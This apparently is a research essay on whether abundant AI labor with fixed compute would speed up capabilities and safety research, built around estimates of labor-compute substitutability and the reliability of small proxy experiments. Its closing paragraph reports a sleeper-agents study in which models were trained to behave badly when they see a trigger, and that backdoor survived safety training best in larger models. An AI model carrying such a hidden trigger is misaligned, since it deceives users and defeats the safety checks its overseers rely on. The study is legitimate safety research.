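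Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives the estimate of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, rising to 0.66 after allowing for the guesswork in the data.

This calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second calculation that replaces the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They get this number by dividing research compute by the compute the company uses for training, then multiplying by a factor for how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. They treat this factor as constant, and if it is, it doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

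An example with invented numbers shows why the results differ so much. Over several years, chips become 10 times cheaper relative to wages. A company's training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold, and its staff triples. Compute per employee grows about 333-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, so σ is about 2.5.

In the same example, each near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as much computation at a tenth of the price per unit, so it has become 100 times as expensive relative to wages. The company can run as many of these experiments as before but has three times as many employees, so experiments per employee have fallen to a third. That is a small response to a hundredfold price increase, and it gives a σ of about 0.24. The same behavior that looks very flexible when measured in compute therefore looks quite inflexible when measured in near-frontier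 experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ for near-frontier experiments is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also increased.

### The one-third assumption

Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research each year. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four companies in every year and call it the coarsest of their variables.

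The ratio of research compute to training compute may be wrong. It puts research compute at a third of training compute, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which would make research compute about nine times training compute. The two figures probably use different definitions of training. If the ratio is off by the same factor every year, the error changes only the constant and not the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias both estimates.

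The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is especially problematic for near-frontier experiments, because it implies that the number a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate "badly wrong".

This estimate contains no independent information about experiments, because they calculate research compute as training compute divided by three. With training compute held constant, only headcount can respond to prices. In effect, they tested whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when chips became cheaper relative to wages. The companies didn't, so the estimate came out near zero. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation, which also helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data.

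The invented company shows how much the assumption matters. If the number of near-frontier experiments it could run had fallen tenfold, experiments per employee would have fallen 30-fold, and σ would be about 0.74 instead of 0.24. If the number had tripled along with the staff, σ would be zero. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, says that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If this is true of the four companies, the one-third assumption biases the estimate toward zero.

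The estimate of 2.58 has a related weakness. Because research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, the estimate measures how training compute per employee responded to prices. Companies also trained larger models because they were better products, which would have raised compute per employee even if researchers had not changed how they worked. Whitfill and Wu concede that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

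### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Calculation | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
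| Only DeepMind | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as "qualitatively similar" in all cases, but this is true only of the near-frontier column, where every estimate is close to zero or below it and relies on the same one-third assumption. In the raw-compute column, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculate compute prices, which makes labor and compute complements instead of substitutes. The 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1, so the data are also compatible with a σ of exactly 1, but not with anything close to 2.58. Whitfill and Wu don't explain why σ falls so far, or why they prefer the prices behind their main result.

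If the two illustrative teams have 100 times the labor and σ is 0.89, capabilities research speeds up 4.7-fold and safety research 32-fold, a safety advantage of 6.7. If σ is 2.58, capabilities research speeds up about 26-fold and the safety advantage is 2.8. The difference comes from a change in how one price is calculated.

The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because the usual method for grouped data like these works well with dozens of companies but tends to give standard errors that are too small with only four. Whitfill and Wu's wider standard error for the near-frontier estimate, which allows for guesswork in the data, is 0.42, so σ could be as high as about 0.7.

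The two estimates can't both be right, and Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. They have better data for raw compute. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so lowers it from 2.58 to near zero. This is evidence against the higher estimate, but it doesn't establish the lower one, because both models could be wrong.

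### The inference from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, people who argued about compute bottlenecks had to use estimates of σ from other industries. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that if σ is similar in AI research, then without more chips, AI systems would stop improving AI software faster and faster before its efficiency had risen tenfold. It also said that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

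Davidson reconstructed the calculation behind this conclusion. He gave compute and labor equal weights and set ρ to −0.4, which is close to a σ of 0.7. With these values, progress can speed up by a factor of at most about 6. Other economic estimates he had heard of imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The manufacturing figure may be lower than 0.7. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labor markets in developing economies, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from a 2021 version of the same research. It notes that these estimates are for traditional capital and aren't specific to AI.

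Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Abundant labor could save a lot of compute, for example by stopping bad experiments early. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to save, so he expects manufacturing data to exaggerate how much compute limits AI research.

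However, a skeptic can answer that many of these savings happen only once. If better planning shows that four fifths of a company's experiments were unnecessary, the company can do five times as much useful work with its chips, but it can't save the same compute again next year. Davidson based his judgment about the maximum speed on thinking through such possibilities and discussing them with AI researchers. Nobody has observed research with nearly unlimited labor, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could accept that the maximum speed is low.

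### Long-run data and better researchers

Davidson also points out that economists find higher values of σ when they study longer periods. He cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that σ is low when many new workers first arrive, because a firm can't use them well with its existing machines. Under this hypothesis, σ rises toward 1 over the years as people invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks, so the period of low σ might be very short.

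This is a good reason not to rely on short-run manufacturing data, but long-run data have a problem too. Economies accumulate machines as well as workers over decades, so their history doesn't show what happens when one input grows enormously and the other stays fixed. AI researchers might also need many experiments to find out which new ways of working are better, and those experiments would compete for the same chips.

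Davidson also argues that economic estimates show what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas AI workers may also become smarter and think faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast.

If this is right, replacing the median researcher with the best human researcher would take a company to the ceiling of about 6 that Davidson derives from manufacturing. Even the smartest possible AI researchers could then add almost nothing, which seems unlikely. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the people surveyed may not have considered whether the improved staff would have enough chips. We also can't infer much about σ from this argument, because a researcher who chooses better experiments makes each chip more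 productive, whereas in the formula, better researchers count only as more labor.

The history of AI is further evidence against a low σ, at least for raw compute. Suppose a company starts by spending equal amounts on labor and compute, and its compute then grows 1,000 times as much as its labor. With ρ at −0.4, its spending on compute should fall to a sixteenth of its spending on labor, or about 6 percent of its budget. Computing power for AI has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models, so compute clearly still matters.

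This objection mostly doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because companies have to buy many more chips just to keep running the same number of them. Davidson answers that if the number of these experiments had fallen as much as he says and they were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. But the number of researchers grew too, and the growth of compute may have caused some of the progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the transformer brings large gains when a model is trained with a lot of compute and relatively small ones when it isn't. Past progress may therefore overstate what researchers can achieve without more chips.

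Davidson doesn't claim that compute will never hold back progress. If both inputs have equal weight and labor grows 1,000-fold, progress speeds up about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0, and the gap widens quickly beyond that. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that companies will achieve a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. (Effective training compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

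### New ideas can stretch compute

The speedup formula describes a single moment, in which labor increases and compute stays fixed. But more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson argues that this undermines the skeptics' argument, which depends on one input staying fixed. Halving the compute each experiment needs raises the limit on a field's progress as much as doubling its chips.

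Whitfill and Wu include some of this feedback by placing the formula inside an equation for progress over time:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a constant, and λ accounts for duplicated work, as in the previous section. As algorithms get better, each further proportional improvement becomes easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if φ is below 1. Better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on its chips, so labor increases with A. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced the same acceleration.

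But in this equation better algorithms increase only labor. If they also increased the number of useful experiments in the same proportion, doubling A would double both inputs, and therefore research effort, whatever σ is. Compute would then stop being a hard limit even if labor couldn't replace it at all. The condition for accelerating progress would become φ + λ > 1, which is the condition Whitfill and Wu derive for inputs that are good substitutes. They consider it at least possible that this condition holds.

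This argument fails if the number of near-frontier experiments is what matters. Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for training and research by the same proportion. A company that uses the gains to train a more capable model also needs more demanding experiments, so it can't run more of them than before. It could avoid this by holding the capability of its largest model constant for a while and using all the saved compute for research.

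The feedback also affects the estimate from raw compute. Suppose algorithms became 10 times as efficient while the invented company's chips became 10 times cheaper. The price of useful computation would then have fallen 100-fold relative to wages, and useful computation per employee would have risen 3,330-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.8 instead of 2.5. Labor and compute still substitute for each other, but less easily than Whitfill and Wu's method would suggest.

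Safety teams also benefit from more efficient algorithms, even when capabilities researchers invent them. If the compute needed for an experiment falls by the same factor in both fields, the ratio between their ceilings doesn't change. The additional progress in capabilities would still leave safety researchers less time.

### The evidence in late 2026

Two papers from September 2026 treat σ as an open question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings "inconclusive". The paper says that, apart from data quality, the main problem is that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute increases with the size of training runs.

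Whitfill and Cunningham summarized the paper in an informal note for METR, an organization that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They list experiments, data, training compute and inference compute among the possible bottlenecks. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in capabilities.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed. They read the limited data as suggesting that AI systems couldn't set off an explosion in software progress alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They say more data are needed to determine whether experiments do have to grow this way. The near-zero estimate has nevertheless become a standard reference for the skeptical view. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, cites Whitfill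 and Wu for the claim that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labor.

Some questions about the present can be answered without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on an index of AI capabilities raised research effort by at least 15 percent. A rough calculation from Anthropic engineers' own reports of their productivity gives about 9 percent per point, which is probably too high. But predicting what happens once AI labor is plentiful requires σ, because it determines how quickly such gains shrink when labor grows and compute doesn't.

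### Trials and surveys

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. Random assignment would solve a basic problem with company data. Companies may hire people and buy chips for the same reason, such as expecting a breakthrough, regardless of the prices.

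An experiment could divide similar teams into four groups: one keeps its usual resources, one gets more labor, one gets more compute, and one gets more of both. If ten times the labor brings only twice the progress, the cause could be a shortage of chips or duplicated work. The group that gets more of both is needed to distinguish these causes. If ten times as much labor and compute brings ten times the progress, duplication isn't the problem.

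Cunningham and colleagues warn that such a trial would be expensive, and suggest reducing the cost by using AI labor instead of human labor. This could also make the results much more informative by allowing a larger increase in labor, since the speedup depends little on σ when labor only doubles. With ten times the labor, a team like the illustrative capabilities team would speed up by a factor of 1.6 at σ = 0.5, 2.5 at σ = 1 and 3.7 at σ = 2.58. Companies could run ten times as many agents for a few months, whereas few could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment.

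The trial would still need a measure of research progress that works across different projects, which is difficult to find in capabilities research and harder in safety. AI agents also have different strengths from human researchers, so a trial with current agents might show mainly which tasks they can't do yet. A few months may also be too short for teams to reorganize their work, in which case the trial would measure the low short-run σ that Jones describes.

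The manager survey from the previous section is the cheapest of the three proposals. It has the same difficulty with small increases, and managers also have a reason to exaggerate their need for whichever input they want more of. A company could reduce this problem by comparing managers' predictions with what happens when their teams get more chips or agents.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI workers. With several years of these figures, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's calculation without the one-third assumption.

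### What σ might be for safety research

These estimates are all for either manufacturing or whole AI companies, where most research is about capabilities. Nobody has measured σ for safety research, and it may well vary more between safety projects than between safety and capabilities research.

Raw compute is probably the right measure for safety research on small models of a fixed size. Training an autoencoder on GPT‑2 small takes the same amount of computation every year, so it gets cheaper as chips improve. Near-frontier experiments are a better measure for research on how pretraining shapes the newest models, because those experiments have to grow with the models. A fixed stock of chips therefore limits frontier research more and more as models grow, while the limit on small-model research doesn't tighten. This difference doesn't imply that σ is 2.58 for small-model research and zero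 for frontier research.

Testing finished models falls between the two, because the compute needed for a fixed set of tests grows with the size of the model but not with the amount of training text. In the example of the invented company, if model size and training text grew by the same factor, the tests would become about 3 times as expensive relative to wages, while a near-frontier training experiment would become 100 times as expensive.

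If each field could have either of Whitfill and Wu's two values, the safety advantage with 100 times the labor could range from 0.04 to 71. It is 71 with 2.58 for safety and zero for capabilities. With the values swapped, it is 0.04, because capabilities research speeds up 26-fold while safety research doesn't speed up at all.

Less extreme values favor the illustrative safety team. Suppose Davidson is right that σ is between 0.83 and 1 for capabilities research, and safety research is only about as flexible as manufacturing, with a σ of 0.71. The safety advantage is then between 2.6 and 4.1. The safety team would fall behind only if its σ were below about 0.55, assuming a σ of 1 for capabilities, or below about 0.47, assuming a σ of 0.83 for capabilities.

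But this margin exists only because the safety team has a compute share of 0.2. A team that studies how pretraining shapes the newest models might have a share of 0.6, like the capabilities team. With the same increase in labor, that team would speed up less than the capabilities team if labor replaced compute even slightly less easily in its work.

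## Small experiments as stand-ins for large training runs

A capabilities team that can't get more chips can still run more experiments by making each one smaller. Researchers do this with proxy experiments, which are small runs meant to predict the results of larger ones. If AI workers become better at making these predictions, the shortage of compute will slow capabilities research less, and safety research will lose some of the advantage it gets from depending less on compute.

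### Counting useful experiments

In their near-frontier calculation, Whitfill and Wu allow for this possibility with a factor they call x:

number of useful experiments = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Suppose a company has as much compute for research as it uses to train its largest model. If only full-size experiments are informative, x is 1 and the company can run one useful experiment. If it can learn just as much from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000.

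A constant x doesn't loosen the limit on research, however large it is, because today's pace already reflects it. Suppose x is 1,000, the largest training runs take 10²⁷ FLOP, and a useful experiment takes 10²⁴. If training runs grow tenfold, a useful experiment grows to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP stay useful only if x rises to 10,000. Whitfill and Wu note that their conditions for explosive progress don't change if x is fixed, for example because AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating from small runs.

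In the speedup formula, increasing x has the same effect as adding chips. The table shows the safety advantage for the two illustrative teams when both have 100 times their present labor and the same chips as before.

| Change in x | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Tenfold rise for both teams | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Tenfold rise for the capabilities team only | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

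The size of x today matters less than whether AI labor can raise it, and for which team. Safety keeps most of its advantage at σ = 0.5 if x rises for both teams, but it can lose all of it if only capabilities researchers learn to use smaller runs. For the capabilities team to catch up, its x has to rise about 3-fold at σ = 0.5, 13-fold at σ = 0.83, and 22-fold at σ = 1.

### Extending a curve from small runs

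The best-known way to predict a large run is to fit a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as training compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A common formula is:

loss = a ÷ C^b + c

Researchers train several small models and fit a curve that relates their losses to training compute, C. The fitted values a and b describe how fast the loss falls as C grows, and c is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Researchers then use the curve to calculate the loss for a much larger C.

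Suppose a team has two recipes for training a model and enough compute for three small runs of each. Both recipes have a loss floor of 1.8. Recipe A has an exponent b of 0.154, a value that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives for the part of the loss above the floor. Recipe B starts out worse but has a slightly higher exponent, 0.17.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss with A | Loss with B |
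|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 |
| 10 | 2.642 | 2.679 |
| 100 | 2.390 | 2.394 |
| 1,000,000 (predicted) | 1.943 | 1.924 |

To predict the last row for recipe A, the team subtracts the floor from each measured loss, which leaves 1.200, 0.842 and 0.590. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this remainder by about 0.70. Four more tenfold increases reduce it to 0.143, and adding back the floor gives 1.943.

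Recipe A wins all three small comparisons, but B is better at full size, where a team using A would need 2.5 times as much compute to match it. A team that picks the winner of the small runs therefore chooses the wrong recipe. Fitting a curve to the small runs identifies the better recipe, but only if the measurements are precise. If the result from the largest of B's small runs were 0.03 too high, B's predicted lead would vanish.

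The prediction depends on the formula too. Recipe A's three losses also roughly fit a curve with no floor and an exponent of about 0.05, the value that nearly all studies using this simpler formula report, according to the same survey. That curve predicts a loss of 1.52 at full size instead of 1.94, even though the two formulas differ by at most about 0.04 on the small runs.

OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a curve with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to make a highly accurate prediction of the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI was predicting how one method would perform when scaled up. Choosing between methods requires predicting differences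 that may be much smaller than the total loss, so this result does not show that x is 10,000.

Researchers also drew wrong conclusions from small runs about how to scale models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used small runs to estimate how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Its measurements implied that model size should grow roughly as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with 1,000 times the compute would make the model about 155 times larger and use only 6 or 7 times as much text. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study, named after the model it produced, found that both should grow at the same rate, or about 32-fold each in this example.

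*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that later work traced the error to the small size of the original models, some uncounted parameters, and a setting that the researchers had held constant. The two rules give similar results at the sizes the 2020 study tested but diverge at larger ones. By 2023, switching to the better rule was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute, if developers had really followed the old one.

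### Settings that carry over to larger models

Researchers also use small runs to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. An important one is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model. If each small run uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, a team can try fifty learning rates with 5 percent of the compute of one full run. Trying all fifty at full size would take fifty times the compute of one full run.

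The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so the same small change to every weight has a larger total effect. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this by adjusting each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the network's width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Researchers can then find the best learning rate for a narrow model and use it, with these adjustments, for a wide one. μP was designed for changes in width, and researchers need other rules for changes in depth, batch size or length of training.

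Small models can also help researchers fix training runs that break down. In a large run, the loss may shoot up and never recover, which can waste weeks of computation. Small models often train smoothly at the same learning rate, but researchers can provoke some of the same failures by setting the rate much higher. They can then test remedies in hours. This works best for failures already seen in a large run, because researchers have to know what they are trying to reproduce.

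Both techniques save compute without finding a better algorithm. They also make it easier to compare algorithms fairly, since a new method can lose a comparison only because its settings are wrong. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate at each model size, but they warn that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could still change their results. They mention that researchers long considered the training method SGD much worse than Adam, another training method, for the networks behind language models. A later study found only a very small gap when the settings were right.

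### Ranking training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough test of proxy experiments, examines the choice of training data. It trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes (different collections of text and ways of filtering and mixing them), 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. It then compared every pair of recipes on ten multiple-choice tests to see how often the recipe that scored higher at a small size also scored higher at 1 billion parameters.

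Experiments with 150-million-parameter models identified the right recipe in about 80 percent of the 300 possible pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. In many of the roughly 60 pairs they got wrong, the two recipes probably performed similarly, so the wrong choice would matter little.

Each model read 100 tokens per parameter, so a model with 150 million parameters needed about a forty-fourth of the compute of one with a billion. That suggests an x of 44 before adjusting for accuracy. By the usual measure of information, an answer that is right 80 percent of the time carries 28 percent as much as a certain one. On this crude calculation, 44 small comparisons provide about as much information as 12 full-size ones.

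Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes. None predicted the winner better than ranking the recipes at one small size with the same compute. Curve fitting should do better when one recipe overtakes another, as in the example of A and B, and the researchers often saw trends cross. But they had difficulty telling real crossings from random variation between runs. At 1 billion parameters, repeating the same run could change a test score by around two percentage points.

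Better measurements helped much more than better curves. Small models often get almost every answer to a hard question wrong, so counting correct answers reveals little. Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded how much probability a model gave to the right answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing it. On five benchmarks, including two coding tests, this let them predict over 80 percent of the comparisons with 0.01 percent of the compute, or 10,000 small experiments for each large one. This method didn't help with two math tests. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, they could predict the result only from partly trained versions of the large models.

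A change of settings can also make small models more reliable guides to larger ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, small models' rankings of data recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with larger models' rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models tested. Researchers didn't need larger small models for this, only to think of the change and check that it worked. Abundant AI labor might find such improvements more often.

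However, the largest models in DataDecide have 1 billion parameters and took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP each to train, around a four-hundredth of the compute used for GPT‑3. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to predictions from very small models to small ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers can't establish from small models alone whether their results hold at a larger scale. Somebody has to train larger models to check. For example, a careful small experiment can show that a data filter improved the small model, but not that it would improve a large one. The same review cites evidence that small models become poor guides to data selection when other training settings change.

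### From loss to abilities

Companies want models that can write software or prove theorems, and loss is only an indirect measure of such abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. After a suitable transformation, a linear trend fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

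Small models score near zero on some tasks that larger models can do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only when pretraining loss falls below a threshold. If every small model in an experiment has a loss above that threshold, they all fail, and the experiment can't show which training method is better for the task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews research showing that performance on other tasks falls as models get larger, or falls and then rises. Measuring probabilities instead of counting correct answers removes some but not all of this irregularity.

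More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. An architecture team can therefore compare designs by their loss and largely ignore the unpredictable tests. A data team can't do this, because changing the data changes how loss relates to abilities. This may be a serious limitation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

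Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, is probably even harder to study at small scale. Suppose a large model solves a kind of problem once in ten attempts and a small model once in a million. The large model gets regular rewards to learn from, while the small one gets practically none, whatever the training method. Researchers can give the small model easier problems, but a method that works on those may not be the best for the hard problems. Companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell how well researchers predict its effects.

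### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements look modest in small models and become large only in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues studied this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network researchers commonly used for language before 2017, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to 2017 compute levels gives an efficiency gain of about 77-fold. At 2023 levels, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is 352-fold, even with the old rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

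By contrast, most of the later improvements they tested saved about the same share of compute in small models as in larger ones. These were changes to individual components of the transformer, and most saved less than half. In a small model, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

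In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, 88 percent of this gain came from two changes whose value depends on scale: the transformer and the better rule for dividing compute. They conclude that researchers may have trouble recognizing the most valuable ideas before using a lot of compute on them. Some ideas that improve large models might even make small ones worse.

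But the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating curves from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of about 10²² FLOP. The researchers acknowledge that small errors in the exponents would change it considerably. If we distrust long extrapolations from small runs, we should also be cautious about this figure.

The transformer also counts against the view that small experiments miss important ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which is equivalent to around 30 hours on one H100. The transformer's advantage at small scale was only a fraction of what it later became, but it was big enough to notice. Small experiments are most likely to miss ideas that save 10 percent of compute, or none, in a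 small model but would save much more in a large one.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what gains of this kind would mean for a company with abundant AI labor and fixed compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 5 and T is 10, capability is 50. Raising A to 10 doubles capability to 100, but it stays at 100 even if A rises to 1,000, because the company lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithms. At that point, even small experiments that perfectly predicted the results of large training runs wouldn't help.

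They also suggest another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make the best use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. One piece of evidence for this view comes from GPT‑2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. By 2026, better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to match its loss by a factor of about 700, or about 2.5 a year.

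### Have small runs already become more useful?

As described in the previous section, Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments became much scarcer over ten years but algorithmic progress didn't slow. In his note for Forethought, he suggests that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute, in which case x would keep rising.

Barnett's data offer some support. He examined 36 pretraining innovations used in the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek‑V3, and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Among the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training notable models grew 4- to 5-fold a year. If both trends held over the same years, the compute used to introduce an innovation shrank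 relative to that of a training run by a factor of 1.6 to 2 each year. Over five years, that would raise x 10- to 30-fold.

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than it took to train GPT‑2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine required almost no computation. Many of these make a calculation faster without changing its result, so researchers can tell whether they work without training a model. A short test may need many chips at once, but researchers don't have to worry about whether the result holds at a larger scale.

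These figures probably make research look less dependent on compute than it is. Barnett counted only published experiments for ideas that succeeded, leaving out failures, early trials and later tests at larger scale. He notes that validating an idea at scale may often take much more compute than the original work. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trends continue, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, about three times what it took to train GPT‑3.

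Skeptics, as Whitfill and Wu describe them, argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full training run. It tests the best 30 with a hundredth of a run each and then tries the most promising one at full size. The first stage uses a tenth of a full run's compute, the second uses three tenths, and the last uses a whole run's worth. With ten times as many ideas, the first stage would take only one full run's worth of compute. But the company would need as much compute as before to confirm each winner, and it would find more winners only if its small experiments could identify them.

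A company can save the cost of the last test by putting the new idea straight into a model it plans to release. But it trains only a few such models a year, and a mistake could ruin one of them.

The history Davidson appeals to can also be read differently. If the transformer's advantage grew with compute, measured efficiency would have kept rising after 2017 even if researchers had discovered nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain much of what others have measured as algorithmic progress. On this reading, the steady pace doesn't show that researchers managed without near-frontier experiments.

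Davidson's argument is therefore good evidence that research doesn't need a constant number of experiments near full size, but weaker evidence that x can keep rising when AI labor grows and the number of chips doesn't. The studies of data selection suggest x can rise at least for a while, since researchers greatly improved small experiments by changing a learning rate or measuring probabilities instead of counting correct answers.

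But finding such improvements took a lot of compute. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100 hours, roughly twice as much as the most compute-intensive safety project in the earlier table, mostly on models large enough to show whether the small ones had been right. Other researchers can reuse the results for free, so the compute needed to raise x once may be modest compared with the compute it saves. A company that wants to keep raising x for larger and larger models would have to repeat these checks at larger scales. AI workers could design better proxies almost without limit, but they would still need large runs to find out which ones to trust.

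This is less of a problem while the largest training runs stay the same size, because a company could check its small experiments against models it has already trained and keep using what it learned. The checks become more expensive again once the company uses its new algorithms to build much more capable models.

### Whether safety findings carry over

Safety researchers who work with small models also can't be sure their results will hold for large ones, and they have fewer tools for checking. Capabilities researchers can compare architectures by loss, because a model has to predict text well to be capable. There is no comparable number for honesty or obedience, and loss can't serve as one because a model that predicts text well can still flatter or deceive its users.

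In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Anthropic researchers trained models to behave badly when they saw a particular trigger, then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. The behavior survived best in the largest models, so a team that tested only small models would have thought the safety training more effective than it was. Because the researchers planted the behavior, the result doesn't show that larger models are more likely to develop it in ordinary training.

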